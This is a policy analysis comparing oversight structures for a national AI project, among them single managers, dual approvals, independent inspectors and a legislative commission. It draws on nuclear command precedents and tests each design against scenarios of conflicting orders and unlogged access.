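*NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019) lists speed and decisiveness among the arguments for giving one person authority over nuclear weapons. Wellerstein finds the argument from decisiveness less persuasive, and notes that Plato made the same argument for dictatorship, reasoning that a ship needs one captain. The argument from speed is also weaker for most decisions about AI, because a training run can usually wait a few days, while a president may have minutes to respond to incoming missiles.

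A single manager can hide bad news or become as hard to remove as Rickover was. The clearest warning sign is that everything outsiders know about the project comes from the manager's office. Another is a long series of reports to Congress that mention no failures, since a project of this kind will have some.

#### Two approvals for critical steps

Under this design, the host department runs the project but needs a second body's consent for a few steps, such as starting a large training run, moving the weights or giving the model wider permissions. Requiring two approvals catches more mistakes but blocks more good work.

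As a hypothetical example, suppose a body wrongly approves 20 percent of dangerous steps and wrongly refuses 10 percent of safe ones. If the lab proposes 100 steps and five are dangerous, a single body will on average approve one dangerous step and block 9.5 safe ones. If two bodies decide independently and both must agree, the chance of approving a dangerous step falls to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, but the chance of blocking a safe one rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. On average, the two bodies will approve 0.2 dangerous steps and block about 18 safe ones. Because requiring both approvals blocks more safe steps, the list of critical steps that need them should be short.

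A second approval adds little protection if one person controls both bodies. According to Wellerstein, China is believed to require the heads of two committees to authorize nuclear use, but the same person heads both. Israel reportedly avoids this problem by requiring the prime minister and the defense minister to agree, with another minister taking the second role when one person holds both jobs.

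The United States would find such a rule harder to write for AI. If both approvers work in the executive branch, the president can probably dismiss either one. Congress can't give the second approval to its own committees or officers, because the Supreme Court has ruled that officers whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. A second approver inside the executive branch can still stop a careless manager or a hurried lab, but it probably can't stop a determined president.

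Failure is easy to miss because the second body can keep signing requests without reviewing them. An overseer should track how often it refuses requests and how long it takes to decide. A body that has refused nothing in two years, or that approves complicated requests in minutes, is probably not reading what it signs. The overseer should also check whether the second body has its own technical staff, as the AEC's storage sites suggest.

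#### Separate director and inspector

One body could direct the project while another only inspected the work. The directing body would remain responsible for results, and the inspecting body would have no deadline to meet. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a version of this split inside the project, with a risk monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. The team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each major stage.

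An inspector who can only write reports may have no effect on a director who is in a hurry. Letting the inspector pause the work for, say, ten days would give others time to read the findings without putting the inspector in charge of the project. The inspector would have to give written reasons and could not pause the same step twice without new evidence.

The Foundation for American Innovation points out that officials with enough access to check a model for hidden loyalties could also shape its behavior. Inspectors should therefore work on a copy that they cannot deploy, and the project should log what they do.

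This design is failing if the inspector's reports mostly repeat the lab's own test results. Other bad signs are access requests that take longer each month and serious findings that remain unresolved after the project has moved on.

#### A commission answerable to the legislature

A commission could watch the executive branch on the legislature's behalf and, unlike a committee, employ full-time specialists. Fixed, staggered terms would keep some experienced members in place when the party in power changes. If only the legislature could remove members, a president who disliked their findings could not fire them.

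The AEC and the Joint Committee came fairly close to this model, and for a time the committee could do more than ask questions. Under a 1958 law, certain military agreements on nuclear cooperation had to wait 60 days, during which the two chambers could block them without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ended that kind of veto in 1983. A US commission today has to be either an executive body whose members the president can probably remove or a legislative body that cannot give the lab binding orders. The legislative body seems better for oversight, provided nobody expects it to manage the project. Countries with different constitutions could give such a commission the power to stop work.

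A commission can fail by growing too fond of the project, as critics said the Joint Committee did. Its members would then ask for a larger lab budget more often than they published a criticism. A commission can also fail by becoming a weapon of the majority party, in which case its conclusions would change after elections even though the test results had not.

### Rules that every design needs

The charter should name one official to settle conflicting orders, with authority over every agency that can issue one. In the US executive branch, that means the president or someone to whom the president has delegated the decision in writing. The charter should also set a deadline for the decision, because an AI lab could train and release a new model in about three months. In February 1961, the Atomic Energy Commission delayed Eisenhower's final order to send out more nuclear weapons so that Kennedy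 could review it, and Kennedy took 102 days to approve most of it. Production was already behind schedule, so the delay had a limited effect on deliveries, but the Department of Defense history describes the effect on war plans as critical.

A deadline of three working days would be reasonable for most disputes. The charter should also specify what the lab does in the meantime. It could continue routine work but take no irreversible step, such as releasing weights. The Federation of American Scientists describes agencies that deliberately skip joint meetings and then complain at the last moment that nobody consulted them. To discourage this, an agency that misses the deadline on a routine order should lose its right to object. For critical steps, silence should count as a refusal, because otherwise a second approver who was too busy to respond would approve them by default.

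Inspectors should share their findings, because three agencies may separately notice small problems that together would justify a pause. Each should write down its own findings first, since an inspector that sees another's conclusion may adopt it. A common register could list what each inspector tested, when, and what remains unresolved. Inspectors with different clearances might see different amounts of detail, but all should be able to see that a finding exists.

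People inside the project also need a way to warn the legislature directly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a dissent channel in which each complaint must be resolved, not just recorded, and a representative argues the case so the employee can stay anonymous. She would also extend legal protection to anyone who reasonably believes speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The present standard, "substantial and specific danger," could fail to protect an engineer who has seen a worrying test result but can't yet explain it. In the United States, Congress would have to establish the channel by statute, because the November 2026 order makes contractors tell the White House about many of the requests they receive from Congress.

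Funding for new training and wider deployment should lapse if the inspector's report does not arrive. As with any funding fence, the condition should be delivery of the report, not a finding that the project is safe. Funding should continue for the guards, the inspectors and the engineers who keep the weights secure, so that a powerful model is not left in an abandoned data center. If an inspector withheld a report to kill the project, Congress could still vote to release the money.

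An annual report would often come too late. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the project report at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and also whenever it scales up its effective computing power by a set amount and as soon as a model shows any ability on an agreed list. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. When she wrote in 2025, OpenAI retested its models after each doubling of effective computing power, Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. She recommends that the project report an ability well before it becomes dangerous enough to require a pause.

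### Three tests of the designs

Suppose the Energy Department hosts the project and a new model does unexpectedly well at hacking. Energy tells the lab to keep it offline for testing, and the Pentagon tells the lab to deliver it by Friday. Under a single manager at Energy, the lab can ignore the Pentagon unless the president overrules the manager. If delivery requires two approvals, one refusal is enough to delay it. A separate inspector can hold the model back for ten days even if the director gives in. A commission answerable to Congress can't settle the dispute, but it can make sure Congress hears about it.

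In the second test, the lab dislikes the delay and asks the Pentagon for help. The single manager design works well as long as no other agency can offer the lab a contract or computing time for the same work. If two agencies must approve, the Pentagon's support can't replace the other agency's consent. Under the third design, the lab's easiest ally is the director, who also wants the project to finish on time, so the director must have no power over the inspector's budget or staff. A commission might later learn of the lab's request from the two agencies' files, but by then the lab may have what it wanted.

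In the third and hardest test, someone on the president's staff asks for access to the model that leaves no record, saying the matter is too sensitive for the usual system. A single manager who refuses may be fired, and if the manager agrees, nobody else may ever know. Requiring two approvers makes the request riskier for the person making it, because both have to agree and either could reveal it. But if the president can dismiss both, they only appear independent, which is the problem shown by the earlier calculation.

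An inspector can detect the access only by getting logs directly from the data center, and the president might dismiss an executive inspector who reported it. A legislative commission has the best chance of exposing it. The law could require the data center to send the commission an automatic record of who used the model, when and with how much computing power. A sudden gap in these records would be a warning sign. Leaving the text of the requests out of the records would weaken a claim of executive privilege.

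| Design | Opposite orders | Lab seeks a friendlier agency | Unlogged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | Handles it quickly | Handles it if no other agency can pay for the work | Fails; one person to persuade |
| Two approvals | Blocks critical steps; routine orders may still conflict | Handles it for critical steps | Depends on whether the president can dismiss both |
| Director and inspector | Handles it after a short pause | Weak if the director controls the inspector | May detect it, but the inspector may be dismissed |
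| Legislative commission | Can't settle it | May expose it, usually late | Can't prevent it, but has the best chance of exposing it |

No design is fast, makes responsibility clear and resists capture all at once. A single manager is the fastest and the easiest to hold responsible, but also the easiest to capture. Requiring a second body's approval makes capture harder but slows the work, and each body can blame the other for a delay. Separate inspection slows the work less than a second approval does and leaves the director responsible, but it protects the project only if someone acts on the findings. A legislative commission is the hardest for a president to control but has the least power to stop anything quickly.

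For a full national AI project in the United States, the best choice is probably one manager to give all routine orders and a second body that must approve a few steps that are hard to reverse. An inspector could impose a short pause, and a commission under Congress would receive the access records automatically. A program like Genesis needs less than this today because it mostly applies AI to science. A manager and an inspector with separate budgets would probably be enough.

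The combination also needs a rule for emergencies. Some proposals for nuclear weapons would require two more officials to consent to a launch but let the president act alone if nobody could reach them. An AI project should usually let any one of its overseers stop the model in an emergency instead, but still require two to start it or widen its permissions. The exception is a defense that must respond in seconds, such as protecting a power grid from an attack. For these cases, both approvers would have to agree in advance on exactly what the system may do, and the permission should expire unless they renew it.
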